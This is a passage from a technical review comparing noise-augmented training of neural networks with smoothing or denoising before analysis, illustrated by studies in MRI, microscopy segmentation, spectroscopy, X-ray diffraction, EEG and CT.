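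*Resolving quantitative MRI model degeneracy with machine learning* (2023) found a bias of this kind in brain scans. Fitting white-matter voxels from different starting points gave two clusters of solutions with comparable likelihoods. A network trained on both clusters gave estimates shifted towards their mean. When the training set left out the ambiguous combinations, the estimates came close to those from a longer scan protocol without the ambiguity, though a slight bias remained. This remedy requires knowing which cluster to leave out.

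Neighbouring points can supply some of the missing information. *Improved three component IVIM fitting using physics-informed neural network* (2026) describes a form of MRI that separates blood flow from diffusion in tissue by fitting a sum of three decaying exponentials to each voxel. The fastest and slowest decays each dominate part of the measurement, but the middle one overlaps with both, so different combinations of its speed and its share of the signal can fit equally well. On simulated data, networks that used spatial information estimated the middle component more accurately than networks that did not.

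The number of points detected as ambiguous does not have to rise with the noise. For one scan protocol without noise, *Bayesian Insights into Exchange and Restriction in Gray Matter Diffusion MRI* (2025) found that a parameter's probability distribution had more than one solution in 0.5% to 5.1% of grey matter voxels, depending on the parameter. Noise seemed to lower the number detected, even though it increased the uncertainty, because it widened the distributions, and two peaks that overlap enough look like one.

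Smoothness is therefore weak evidence that a map is correct. *Multiparameter Uncertainty Mapping in Quantitative Molecular MRI using a Physics-Structured Variational Autoencoder* (2026) warns that the scatter between neighbouring voxels can understate the true uncertainty when a neural network makes the estimates. The network's map of one parameter, a chemical exchange rate, looked smoothed. Continuity is still a useful check where the right answer is unknown, as with the supercurrent maps discussed later, because breaks in a map can reveal an error.

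### What pixel scores hide

Most segmentation studies report the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's output and the correct image:

Dice = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

TP counts the line pixels the network found, FP the background pixels it marked as line, and FN the line pixels it missed. The 200-pixel line with four missing pixels still has a Dice score of 0.99. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, 99.99% of the pixels would be right. *Efficient Betti Matching Enables Topology-Aware 3D Segmentation via Persistent Homology* (2024) makes the same point about blood vessels, which a few wrong voxels can disconnect or join while the Dice score hardly changes.

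Scores that include the background can stay high even when a network misses much of the structure. In *A novel attention mechanism for noise-adaptive and robust segmentation of microtubules*, Ait Laydi, Cueff and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated, noisy microscope images of microtubules, the thin protein filaments that help give cells their shape. In the harder of two data sets, the filaments faded towards their ends. The best network scored 0.97 on intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. But it found only 73% of the filament pixels, and its errors were concentrated at the faint ends. Its Dice score of 0.78 would correspond to an IoU of about 0.64 for the filaments alone, so the 0.97 evidently includes the background, which is easier to classify. In the data set without fading, the same design found 93% of the filament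 pixels. Both networks had trained on noisy images, so training with noise did not enable the network to recover ends that the simulated microscope had barely recorded.

Other measures look at the structure directly.

- A connected component is a group of pixels that touch one another. The example line should have one component and has about five. Mathematicians call this count the zeroth Betti number, and the first Betti number counts holes, which false bridges can create.
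- Centreline overlap thins each structure to a skeleton one pixel wide. It checks how much of the true skeleton lies inside the network's output, and how much of the output's skeleton lies inside the true structure. Shaving one pixel off each side of a vessel ten pixels wide removes 20% of its area but leaves the centreline score unchanged. For a line that is only one pixel wide, this measure is as blind to small gaps as the pixel score.
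- Path measures compare the shortest route between two points in the output with the true route. A single gap can force a long detour or remove the route altogether.

*Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for more Effective Delineation* (2021) found five connectivity measures in the recent literature and no consensus on which was best, so it reported all of them. A particular weakness of component counts is that errors can cancel, so a network that misses one vessel and adds a false one still has the right total. A network that misses every faint vessel may produce very few fragments because it detects so little.

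### Blood vessels in synthetic brain volumes

Chollet, Balbastre and colleagues (2024) tested which simulated imperfections to include when training a vessel-tracing network, in *Neurovascular Segmentation in sOCT with Deep Learning and Synthetic Training Data*. Serial-section optical coherence tomography (sOCT) shines light into a block of brain tissue, records what scatters back from each depth, then slices off the top layer and repeats. Vessels appear only slightly darker than the surrounding tissue. Grainy interference called speckle covers the image, and its grains are often as large as the smallest vessels. The light also weakens with depth, so the stacked layers form bright and dark bands.

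The team trained its networks entirely on synthetic volumes of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels. The vessels were randomly branching tubes, deliberately more varied than real ones, because the only assumption was that a vessel is long and thin. The computer then turned each set of tubes into an image:

1. It divided the tissue into smooth regions of random brightness and made the vessels darker.
2. It gave the inside of the vessels an uneven texture.
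3. It multiplied every voxel by random speckle with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.8.
4. It added bands between 2 and 32 voxels wide.
5. It added random spheres, because round objects in real tissue had often caused false detections.

In their ablation, Chollet and colleagues switched the vessel texture, the bands and the spheres on and off in all eight combinations and trained three networks for each. They tested all 24 networks on a real piece of cortex in which an expert had marked the vessels, then used a linear regression to estimate how much each ingredient changed the scores.

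| Training images | Dice score | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Effect of adding bands | +0.23 | −0.19 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Effect of adding vessel texture | +0.17 | −0.20 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Effect of adding spheres | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.17 |
| All three (sum) | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The network that scored 0.19 was still trained with speckle, which the ablation did not remove. The experiment therefore measures the value of simulating particular image faults on top of random noise, and cannot show how badly a network trained without speckle would have done. Chollet and colleagues had also used the same piece of cortex to design their network and choose its settings, so the scores of the full recipe probably make it look somewhat better than it is.

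The last column matters most for continuity. The added faults sharply reduced false vessels, but the spheres also made the networks miss more real ones. A network that has learned to ignore blobs and bands may also ignore a faint stretch of vessel that resembles one. The two error rates fit the Dice scores best when read as shares of all voxels marked by either the network or the expert, although the study defines them differently.

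When all three ingredients were removed, the networks marked false vessels along the bands. A band is a flat slab, but its edge looks like a long, thin line in a slice through the volume, which may be why the networks mistook it for a vessel. Removing only some of the ingredients had a different effect, and one such network missed many vessels almost entirely. A regression that adds up separate effects cannot represent this interaction, so the gains in the table are averages over the combinations.

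The network trained on the full recipe also seemed to trace vessels more continuously than the experts, especially across layers where the contrast changed. The team judged this by eye and reported no component counts. The Dice score counts each extra stretch as a false positive, although Chollet and colleagues think many are real vessel. On eight small patches from other brains, two people agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). The network did not agree significantly less with either person than they did with each other, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only eight patches.

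Gaibor, Bintsi and colleagues (*AxonSynth*, 2026) applied a similar method to axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, and did count components. They trained a network on synthetic volumes with random density, contrast, blur and noise, then tested it on ten annotated patches of real brain tissue. On the human patches, the network's Dice score was 0.857, compared with 0.868 for a plain brightness threshold, using a version of the score that does not penalise errors close to correct voxels. The network's component count was off by 3,377 on average, and the threshold's by 22,504. On macaque tissue, the errors were 808 for the network and 14,081 for the threshold.

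Even so, the network's output had 4.7 times as many components as the annotations. A classical filter for tube-shaped objects had the smallest count error on human tissue, 1,458, but found only 64% of the axon voxels, compared with 84% for the network. The results show that synthetic training can reduce fragmentation, but Gaibor and colleagues did not train a version without noise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the noise.

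### Magnetic stripes in real images

In a thin film of magnetic garnet, regions of opposite magnetisation form a maze of dark and bright stripes. Physicists study the points where stripes branch or end, and any gap or false bridge in a segmented image changes the number of these points. *Geometric Analysis of Magnetic Labyrinthine Stripe Evolution via Deep Learning Segmentation* (Okubo, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) uses 444 microscope images of such a film, with noisy, dim areas and smudges that hid parts of the pattern.

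The team trained on clean patches of these real images instead of simulations. They selected high-contrast areas and labeled the dark and bright stripes with Otsu's method, a standard thresholding technique. They then degraded the patches without changing the labels. They added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 120 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, to imitate the sensor's random errors. They imitated smudges by darkening irregular areas with simplex noise, a smooth random texture used in computer graphics, and uneven lighting by randomly changing brightness and contrast. Because the patches already showed real stripes recorded through real optics, the comparison separates the effect of the added degradation from most other differences between simulation and experiment.

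Okubo and colleagues compared four training schemes visually and numerically. The numerical test used 64 hand-labelled patches from low-contrast areas. The F1 score in the table is the same as the Dice score. Stripe length is measured along the skeleton, and a positive error means the measured length was too long.

| Method | F1 score | Average boundary error (pixels) | Stripe length error | Border length error |
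|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otsu threshold, no network | 0.944 | 1.14 | 3.33% | 3.43% |
| Network, no added degradation | 0.940 | 1.24 | 3.33% | 4.79% |
| Gaussian noise and brightness changes | 0.947 | 1.12 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Simplex noise only | 0.943 | 1.19 | 1.19% | 2.29% |
| All three degradations | 0.952 | 1.04 | −0.57% | −0.10% |

The network trained on clean patches did slightly worse than the threshold that had produced its labels. Its output looked much like the threshold's, with ragged edges, as we would expect if it had mostly learned a brightness rule. Training with Gaussian noise and brightness changes smoothed the borders but left the smudges. Simplex noise alone helped only moderately with the smudges, which suggests that it imitates them imperfectly. Training with all the degradations removed the smudges best.

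The F1 scores differ by only 0.012 across the four networks, while the border length error falls from 4.79% to 0.01%. Border length is more sensitive to ragged edges and false branches, but gaps shorten a stripe and false branches lengthen it, so the two errors can cancel. The 0.01% error therefore does not show that Gaussian noise gave the most accurate stripes. Okubo and colleagues do not report the number of breaks for the four schemes. They also calculated these scores on the same 64 patches they used to choose when to stop training, and give no spread across repeated runs, so small differences between the schemes may not be reliable. On separate test images, the fully augmented network had an F1 score of 0.953, against 0.948 for the threshold, and a border length error of 1.16%, against 2.90%.

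### Building continuity into the training

Ordinary training losses add up the errors of individual pixels. A one-pixel gap in an image of 65,536 pixels barely changes the total, so training does little to close it. One response is to give line pixels more weight. Ait Laydi and colleagues reduced the weight of the background to a quarter of the filaments' weight. The share of filament pixels found rose from 66% to 73%, but the share of marked pixels that were correct fell from 91% to 84%. This weighting treats all filament pixels alike, whether or not missing them would break a line.

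Continuity-aware losses instead penalise errors in the structure. The centreline Dice loss (clDice) compares skeletons. Others use persistent homology, which tracks how components and holes appear and vanish as the threshold changes, to find the pixels where the structure breaks. *ContextLoss* (Schacht, Greving and colleagues, 2025) widens the penalty to the area around each error, and reports that its loss repaired up to 44% more missed connections than competing methods.

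Liu and Zhang (2025), in *A Conditional Generative Framework for Synthetic Data Augmentation*, used a skeleton loss at an earlier stage. They had few annotated microscope images of cell filaments (25 of microtubules and 2 of actin for training), so they trained a second network to turn a drawing of filaments into a realistic image. Its loss included the term

‖S(y) − S(G(x))‖₁,

where x is the drawing, y the real image, G(x) the generated image and S the operation that reduces an image to its skeleton. The term penalises the generator for producing broken filaments. The segmentation network then trained on real images plus 100,000 generated patches, half of each filament type.

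For actin, adding images from a generator without the skeleton term raised the IoU from 0.904 to 0.933, and images from a generator with the term raised it to 0.947. The skeleton IoU, which compares centrelines, rose from 0.958 to 0.963 and then to 0.966. Microtubules showed the same pattern, with the IoU rising from 0.944 to 0.954 in total and the skeleton IoU from 0.978 to 0.987. Most of each gain came from the generated images and the rest from the skeleton term. Liu and Zhang saw fewer breaks in the example outputs but did not count them.

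The generator also learned to imitate the noise and uneven background of real microscope images, so this approach is still a form of noise augmentation, with a noise model learned from data. The skeleton term keeps the generated filaments consistent with their labels.

Valverde, Koga and colleagues (2025) compared continuity losses and augmentation more directly in *TopoMortar*. They trained networks to trace the mortar between bricks, a connected pattern that people can label accurately, and tested them on walls similar to those in training and on walls with shadows, graffiti, new colours or objects in front. On the similar walls, seven of the eight losses had the same Dice score, 0.91, but their average error in the number of components ranged from 1.2 to 5.7. The next table gives the component error on the unfamiliar walls.

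| Training loss | Standard augmentation | Random colour changes added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixel loss | 197 | 70 |
| Centreline loss (clDice) | 81 | 17 |

Changing the colours improved the results about as much as changing the loss, and doing both improved them far more than either alone. All the networks also trained with Gaussian noise, so the experiment shows that a continuity loss adds to the benefit of augmentation in general, but it does not measure the benefit of noise. Training took 2.3 hours with the ordinary loss, 3.1 with clDice and 152 with the slowest continuity loss.

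A network can also learn continuity from altered training images. In *Disconnect to Connect*, Valverde, Østergaard and colleagues (2025) erased short stretches of vessels, cracks and tubules from real images, filled the holes with realistic background and left the labels unbroken, so the network had to mark a continuous line where the image showed a gap. They tested the method in 48 combinations of data set, network and loss, all of which already included random Gaussian noise. It usually brought the number of components closer to the true number, including in 14 of the 16 combinations that used a continuity loss (clDice or Warping). Erasures that looked unnatural made the results worse, so artificial gaps, like artificial noise, have to resemble real ones.

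A continuity loss would probably achieve little for a network trained only on clean simulations. The loss penalises breaks in the output, but the network soon traces every line in clean images without a gap. The penalty then falls to almost nothing and gives the optimiser no information about noisy images. Adding noise to the training images creates breaks, which the network can learn to close through training with the loss.

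A network trained to close gaps may also close real ones, because a blocked vessel or a severed axon can look like a line that noise has interrupted. The erasure method generally did not increase false positives on its four data sets, but a laboratory that studies breaks would need test images with known breaks.

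## Comparisons with smoothing or denoising before the network

Instead of training with noise, a laboratory can smooth or denoise each measurement before giving it to a network trained on clean simulations. This needs no retraining, and smoothing filters are simple and familiar. However, the gain can be small. When Ziegler and colleagues suppressed noise in quantum-dot diagrams with a threshold, the accuracy of a network trained on clean simulations rose by only about three percentage points.

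### What smoothing does to a peak

For example, a peak with height h = 1 and width (standard deviation) w = 2 samples, measured with independent noise of σ = 0.4 on each sample, has an SNR of 2.5. Gaussian smoothing replaces each reading with a weighted average of its neighbours, using bell-shaped weights of width s.

1. Smoothing a Gaussian peak with Gaussian weights adds the squares of their widths, so the new width is √(w² + s²). The area under the peak stays the same, so its height falls to h·w/√(w² + s²).
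2. Independent errors add as squares, so the noise variance becomes σ² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 1/(2s√π) when s is at least 1, so the noise falls to σ/√(2s√π).
3. Dividing the height by the noise gives SNR = (h/σ)·w·√(2s√π/(w² + s²)).

The fraction s/(w² + s²) is largest when s = w, so the SNR is highest when the smoothing width equals the peak's width.

| Smoothing width | Peak height | Noise | SNR | Two equal peaks 5 samples apart |
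|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.5 | Separate |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 4.2 | Barely separate |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 4.7 | Merged |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 3.2 | Merged |

The last column describes the underlying curve without noise. Two equal Gaussian peaks have separate tops only if they are more than twice their width apart. After smoothing, this requires 5 > 2√(4 + s²), or s below 1.5. The setting that maximises the SNR therefore merges the two peaks into one.

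No single smoothing width is best for a curve with peaks of different widths. Smoothing at width 8 raises the SNR of a peak of width 8 from 2.5 to 9.4 but lowers a neighbouring peak of width 2 to a quarter of its height.

Smoothing also creates a new mismatch for a network trained on clean simulations. The network learned from peaks of width 2 but now receives one of width 2.8 and height 0.71. If it reads the height directly, its answer is 29% too low on average. Smoothing also makes the remaining noise in neighbouring readings rise and fall together. When s = w, a tall noise bump has on average the same shape as a smoothed real peak.

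### What a noise-trained network can do with the same peak

Suppose a network has learned the shape and position of the peak and has to estimate only its height. The best unbiased method multiplies each reading by the expected shape and sums the results, which gives a typical error of σ/√(w√π) = 0.212. Smoothing at width 2, reading the top and dividing by 0.71 gives the same error. So for one isolated peak of known width, a well-chosen filter with the right correction is as accurate as any unbiased method.

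The advantage of learned shapes appears when peaks overlap. For two peaks at known positions a distance d apart, the typical error in each height is

0.212/√(1 − ρ²), with ρ = exp(−d²/(4w²)).

At d = 5 the error is 0.217, only slightly worse than for an isolated peak, although smoothing chosen for the best SNR would merge the two peaks. A network can come close to this error if its training examples show which peak shapes occur and where. This is often possible in spectroscopy, because each chemical has peaks in fixed places.

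Noise still limits what the network can recover. If the peaks are only 1 sample apart, their shapes are almost identical, so the error in each height rises to 0.62. A noise-trained network then outputs something close to the average split between the two peaks. Even for an isolated peak, the estimate shrinks towards the training average, as it did for the weak component in the earlier two-component example. If peak heights in the training set have a standard deviation of 0.5, the network keeps about 85% of a peak's difference from the average, but only 18% if the standard deviation is 0.1.

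### Learned denoisers

A neural network can also replace the filter. It is usually trained to recover clean simulated curves from copies with added noise. This is noise augmentation, except that the target is the clean curve instead of the physical parameters.

Barton, Alakkari and colleagues (2021), in *Convolution Network with Custom Loss Function*, designed such a denoiser to protect peaks in Raman spectra. An ordinary squared-error loss gives every point equal weight, so a network can score well by cleaning long flat stretches while it damages a narrow peak. The team added a second term:

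Loss = MSE(whole spectrum) + α·MSE(region around the tallest peak).

They tried α = 0, 1, 10, 50 and 100 on simulated spectra, and the results stopped improving beyond 50. The training set had 10,000 simulated spectra with Poisson noise.

For the test, the team recorded six sets of 50 spectra from a plastic slide, with a different exposure time for each set, and used a long exposure as the reference. They compared the network with two Savitzky–Golay filters, which fit a polynomial to each window of neighbouring points. One filter smoothed strongly (third order over 9 points) and the other preserved peaks (fifth order over 7 points).

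- The strong filter matched the network over the whole spectrum but made a sharp test peak less accurate than in the raw data for most of the sets.
- The peak-preserving filter left more noise in the rest of the spectrum. Around the test peak, it did better than the network once the raw SNR was above 40.
- For the noisiest spectra, the network did best overall. It improved the SNR by up to a factor of two, both across the whole spectrum and around the peak.

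A simple filter can therefore be the better choice for a strong, narrow peak in fairly clean data. The loss gives extra weight only to the tallest peak in each spectrum, although weaker peaks may be the ones that distinguish two samples. Barton and colleagues measured how closely each curve matched the reference, but did not test whether denoising improved a later analysis.

Even an ideal denoiser can cause errors in the next network. A denoiser trained with squared error returns the average of all the clean curves that could have produced the measurement. Analysing this average gives the same result as the best direct estimate if the final answer is a linear function of the clean curve, as concentrations often are, but may not if the analysis is nonlinear. Suppose a noisy peak of height 1 is equally likely to lie at position 20 or position 30. The denoised curve has two peaks of height 0.5,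 and a classifier trained on clean curves may report two substances instead of one. A classifier trained directly on noisy curves can give each position a probability of 50%.

*Probabilistic denoising for reliable signal extraction in spectroscopy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a learned denoiser that introduced a false physical effect. Kim and Kim used photoemission, in which light knocks electrons out of a material and a detector records their energies and directions. They tested a copper-oxide superconductor, a material in which a gap opens in the range of allowed electron energies but closes along certain directions. They gave the denoiser a 12-second recording in which about 98% of the data cells were empty, and compared the result with a five-hour recording.

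The denoised data mostly matched the long recording but showed a gap of 3.3 ± 1.9 meV in a direction where the long recording showed none. Kim and Kim trace this to a small uncertainty in the position of a sharp edge in the spectrum. The standard gap analysis combines the spectrum with its mirror image about that edge, so a slight shift looks like a gap. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and the 95% range for the gap includes zero, which the denoised curve alone would not show.

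After any kind of smoothing, neighbouring points on a curve share much of the same noise, so a later fit that treats them as independent will underestimate its uncertainties. Kim and Kim correct for this by multiplying the fitted uncertainties by √λ, where λ is the number of neighbouring points over which the curve is correlated.

### Head-to-head results

In an early comparison on images, Koziarski and Cyganek (2017) built a denoising network that did better than the leading filters of the time, and also trained classifiers directly on noisy images. According to Terbe, Orzó and colleagues (2024), in *Hologram Noise Model for Data Augmentation and Deep Learning*, the experiments covered Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), and noise augmentation improved classification more than denoising did, even though the denoiser was good.

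*Learning from Noise* reports the same ranking for event cameras, in which each pixel signals changes in brightness. Across three data sets and several kinds of network, training with injected noise consistently worked better than filtering the noise out.

The evidence from X-ray diffraction is more mixed. A powder of tiny crystals scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. In *XRDiff*, Segal, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to work out the crystal structure from the pattern and the chemical formula. They trained several versions on simulations and tested them on 148 measured patterns from a mineral database. One version received the full clean pattern. Another received only a list of up to 20 peaks, with each peak's position, height, prominence and width, so the background was removed before the data reached the network.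 A third received full patterns with simulated background noise fitted to measurements from the same database.

With one attempt per pattern, the full-pattern network trained on clean data found the right structure less than 1% of the time. The peak-list network, also trained on clean data, found it 12.8% or 15.5% of the time, depending on the training set. With ten attempts, it reached 36.6% and 30.4%. Training with fitted noise came within one or two structures of the peak-list network on one training set, but fell behind on the other as the number of attempts rose.

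Cleaning first clearly matched or beat noise training here, even though the fitted noise resembled the test data and so should have favoured noise training. Peak extraction probably works well here because the physics determines in advance which parts of the curve matter. Segal and colleagues warn that overlapping peaks may limit the method. Its cap of 20 peaks also discards the weakest peaks of a complicated pattern.

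A related experiment had the opposite result. *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants* (2026) describes networks that estimate the dimensions of a crystal's repeating unit. On the same mineral database, the original full-pattern network, trained with noise fitted to that database, outperformed the alternatives, including a network given a list of up to 30 peaks.

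### Smoothing width and missed crystals

Many laboratories combine smoothing with noise training. In *Scalable machine learning framework for multiphase identification from powder X-ray diffraction*, Tong, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on simulated noisy patterns for each crystalline substance, or phase, that a powder mixture might contain. They applied the same Savitzky–Golay smoothing, background removal and amplification of weak peaks to every pattern, simulated or measured. They also varied the smoothing window and tested the networks on 57 measured patterns.

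| Window (points) | True phases found | Reported phases that were correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.2% | 58.9% | 0.737 |
| 11 | 96.4% | 61.9% | 0.754 |
| 21 | 98.2% | 63.4% | 0.770 |
| 31 | 98.2% | 54.5% | 0.701 |
| 41 | 98.2% | 49.8% | 0.661 |

The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, is highest at an intermediate window width. It falls faster as the window widens than as it narrows, as expected from the peak example. With wide windows, the networks reported more phases that were absent, because closely spaced peaks blurred together and different crystals became harder to tell apart. The networks did not miss more of the phases that were present.

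Detecting weak peaks depended more on the amplification step, which raises each intensity to a power below 1. With a power of 0.3, the networks found 98.2% of the phases. With a power of 1, which leaves intensities unchanged, they found 82.9%, because strong peaks hid the weak ones. Too much amplification made leftover noise look like peaks.

Even after this cleaning, networks trained without noise missed about 8% of the true phases, compared with about 2% for networks trained with noise of up to 3%. The networks trained without noise reported fewer false phases, which gave them a slightly higher F1 score (0.791 against 0.770). Tong and colleagues preferred to miss fewer phases, because a later fitting step can reject a false candidate but cannot recover a missing one. They seem to have run each setting once, so small differences are uncertain. The comparison did not include unsmoothed data.

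### Denoising that removes useful signal

Denoising can make a signal look better yet leave it less useful to a network. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoised but Not Improved*, tested five standard denoising methods on scalp EEG recordings from 22 children with epilepsy. They changed only the preprocessing and kept the seizure detector and its training procedure the same. The detector's F1 score was 0.681 without denoising. The three classical methods lowered it slightly, and the two neural denoisers lowered it by 0.077 and 0.055. The neural denoisers also made the detector worse at ranking seizure periods above normal ones.

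The neural denoisers had learned from artificial mixtures of brain signals with eye or muscle activity. Bao and colleagues suggest that the patterns these denoisers learned to remove overlapped with patterns the detector needed. A different preprocessing transformation, which the team had not trained to remove any particular disturbance, raised the F1 score to 0.749. It reduced the variation within each class by about a quarter without changing the distance between classes. The study covers one detector and one collection of recordings, so the ranking may differ for others.

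Rule-based denoising can fail on thin features such as mouse calls, which appear as narrow ridges on a spectrogram, a map of sound frequency over time. *Training Set Synthesis for Bioacoustic Denoising* (2026) compares a learned denoiser with a rule-based one that first estimates where the ridge lies. On calls where that estimate was wrong, a classifier trained on the original data had an F1 score of 69%, compared with 60% after training on rule-cleaned data and 72% after training on data from the learned denoiser. On recordings that neither the denoiser nor the classifier had seen, the scores were 57%, 60% and 61% respectively. The classifier also applied its built-in noise reduction to all three versions, so the original data were not entirely raw.

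### When cleaning first helps

A denoiser's only input is the measurement, so its output cannot contain more information about the right answer than the measurement does. This is the data processing inequality, and it implies that an ideal classifier never benefits from denoising. However, *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that a classifier trained on a limited number of examples can benefit from it.

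They consider two classes of measurements with d readings each, centred on μ and −μ, with Gaussian noise of size σ. The classifier estimates each class's average from N examples and assigns a new measurement to the nearer average. If S = ‖μ‖²/σ² and d is large, its error rate is about

Q(√S/√(1 + (1 + d/(2S))/N + d/(4SN²))),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The terms with N in the denominator come from errors in the estimated averages. A suitable preprocessing step keeps the direction that separates the classes and reduces the number of dimensions from d to k. This replaces d with k in the formula, which lowers the error for any finite N.

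With d = 2,000, S = 2.25 and 500 examples per class, the formula gives an error of 13.8%. Halving the number of dimensions lowers it to 10.6%. With unlimited examples, the error falls to 6.7% in both cases, so the preprocessing has no effect.

Turgeman and Tirer saw the same pattern on small photographs with added Gaussian noise. They trained one classifier on the noisy images and another on denoised versions, and the second had a lower error rate. The relative reduction in error grew at first as they added labelled images, then shrank as the training set became large. The maximum reduction was larger at the weaker of the two noise levels they tried. The denoiser had trained on 15,000 further clean images, so the two-step method also had more data.

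A laboratory that simulates its training examples can usually make more of them, which should shrink this advantage. The advantage may persist when simulation is slow, as with the telescope images that took 1.2 minutes each. The second network also needs to train on denoised data. *DODa* (Huizer, Kayhan and van Gemert) compared ways of combining denoising with object detection in images and got the best overall results by optimising the denoiser separately, then training the detector on its output.

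Denoising first is also reasonable when no forward model or labels exist. Martin-Calle, Alvarez-Llamas and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Noise2Noise Denoising Pipeline for High-Throughput Raman Spectroscopy*, mapped the minerals in a rock by recording a 5-millisecond spectrum at each of 64,000 points. They trained their denoiser to predict one noisy recording of a spot from another recording of the same spot. This works because independent noise in the targets does not change the best possible network, as the earlier formula for noisy targets showed.

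The 20 repeats at 704 training points took about 70 seconds of exposure, and the full map took 320 seconds. Denoising improved the SNR more than a hundredfold, and the map still separated the minerals coherently. The method requires the noise to be independent between repeats. At 100 milliseconds per spectrum, averaging reduced the noise more slowly than expected, which suggests that neighbouring recordings share 1/f noise.

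Training directly on noisy simulations makes more sense when simulations take little compute, the noise is well understood and the important features are narrow or overlapping. If the noise is too strong, neither method is enough. *Using machine learning to map simulated noisy and laser-limited multidimensional spectra* (2025) reports that above a certain noise level, accuracy on new simulated spectra dropped quickly while accuracy on the training spectra rose to about 98%. The network was memorising its training examples. Adding fresh noise at every pass would make memorising harder but would not restore the lost signal. The study suggests averaging more measurements in such cases.

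### Smoothed data in a noise-trained network

A laboratory that smooths its measurements out of habit can increase the error of a network trained on unsmoothed noisy data. In the single-peak example, a network that estimates the height by matching the expected shape has a typical error of 0.212 on the raw data. Smoothing the data first at width 2 reduces the scatter of the estimates slightly, to 0.179, but lowers their average from 1 to 0.82, so the total error rises to about 0.26. The network was already averaging the noise, so the extra smoothing removes little of it and distorts the peak.

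Averaging repeated measurements does not distort the peak, but the network then shrinks its estimates too much unless it was trained with the lower noise level that averaging leaves.

However, a network trained on noisy data need not do much worse on cleaner data. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) compares image networks trained directly on noisy images with networks trained on denoised ones. On clean test images, those trained on noisy images did better in most cases. These were general-purpose image networks, though, and their test images were clean, without the broadened features that smoothing leaves.

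A laboratory that wants to keep its smoothing step can apply the same step to the training data, as Tong and colleagues did. The noise has to be added before the smoothing, because smoothing leaves noise as broad bumps that resemble peaks, and the network needs examples of those bumps to learn to ignore them. Noise added afterwards varies independently from point to point, so it doesn't provide those examples.

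## Tests under noise and conditions absent from training

When preparing training data, a laboratory can reproduce its smoothing step exactly but can only estimate the noise in its measurements. Real measurements therefore contain noise that differs somewhat from the simulated noise, and often distortions that nobody simulated. The mildest test keeps the instrument fixed and changes only how the noise is generated. Harsher tests add other kinds of disturbance, such as fog in a photograph or a background under a spectrum.

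### Simulated and measured noise from one instrument

For *Weak signal extraction enabled by deep neural network denoising of diffraction data*, Oppliger, Denner and colleagues (2024) recorded pairs of X-ray diffraction patterns of a copper-oxide superconductor, typically with exposures of 1 and 20 seconds. A charge density wave, a faint periodic ripple in the crystal that appears on the detector as a weak rod, was barely visible in the short exposures. The team trained denoising networks on 3,280 pairs and reserved every pattern with an obvious charge density wave for testing.

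They trained two network designs, IRUNet and VDSR, in two ways. One version learned to turn the real short exposure into the long one. The other started from an artificial short exposure, made by scaling the long one down to a typical short-exposure brightness and drawing a random Poisson count for each pixel. They then located the charge density wave in the denoised patterns and compared its position with that in the long exposure. The table gives the average errors along the pattern's three directions, h, k and ℓ, in thousandths of a reciprocal lattice unit (the natural unit of distance in a diffraction pattern).

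| Network | Training noise | Test noise | h | k | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Measured | 6.6 | 19.4 | 248 |
| IRUNet | Artificial | Artificial | 2.9 | 5.6 | 108 |
| IRUNet | Artificial | Measured | 7.5 | 8.7 | 417 |
| IRUNet | Measured | Measured | 1.9 | 6.5 | 147 |
| VDSR | Artificial | Artificial | 3.8 | 5.8 | 101 |
| VDSR | Artificial | Measured | 4.6 | 7.2 | 262 |
| VDSR | Measured | Measured | 3.2 | 6.3 | 111 |

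Along ℓ, the IRUNet trained on artificial noise gave a larger error on real data than the raw short exposure. The same network more than halved the error on artificial noise, so a test on that noise would not have revealed the problem. VDSR was less affected by the change of noise, and along k the difference between its two versions was smaller than the uncertainty.

Training on measured noise did not give better results than training on artificial noise for every quantity. The two versions of IRUNet were about equally accurate for the width of the peak along ℓ, and both were less accurate than the raw data for its width along h. The artificial noise may also have given worse results partly because of its level. Training on artificial noise of many different strengths improved the results considerably, but adding more artificial data at a similar noise level did not make them as good as those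 from measured noise.

The networks trained on measured diffraction noise also reduced the noise in spectra from resonant inelastic X-ray scattering, a different technique whose detector cannot count single photons. Oppliger and colleagues attribute this to the variety of signals and faults in their training patterns, which included dead pixels and stray rings. They judged the improvement by the visible noise and the height of the peaks above the background, so the test does not show how accurate the cleaned spectra were.

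Kiss, Biguri and colleagues made a similar comparison for X-ray CT in *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (2024). They used 5,000 slices, each scanned once at full tube current and once at a thirtieth of it. They simulated noisy scans by drawing Poisson counts from the full-current scans for a chosen number of photons and letting 5% of the noise leak between neighbouring detector pixels. They trained a U-Net and an MSD-Net, which has far fewer adjustable weights, to clean the raw projections before reconstruction. In a second experiment, they trained both networks to clean the reconstructed image.

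The table shows results on slices with real noise. Each cell gives the structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, followed by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. An increase of 20 decibels means the typical error is ten times smaller.

| Network | Training noise | Cleaned projections | Images from those projections | Cleaned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Simulated | 0.827 / 33.5 | 0.550 / 28.3 | 0.596 / 26.9 |
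| U-Net | Measured | 0.813 / 18.5 | 0.613 / 26.7 | 0.816 / 29.8 |
| MSD-Net | Simulated | 0.751 / 16.3 | 0.385 / 11.6 | 0.762 / 30.6 |
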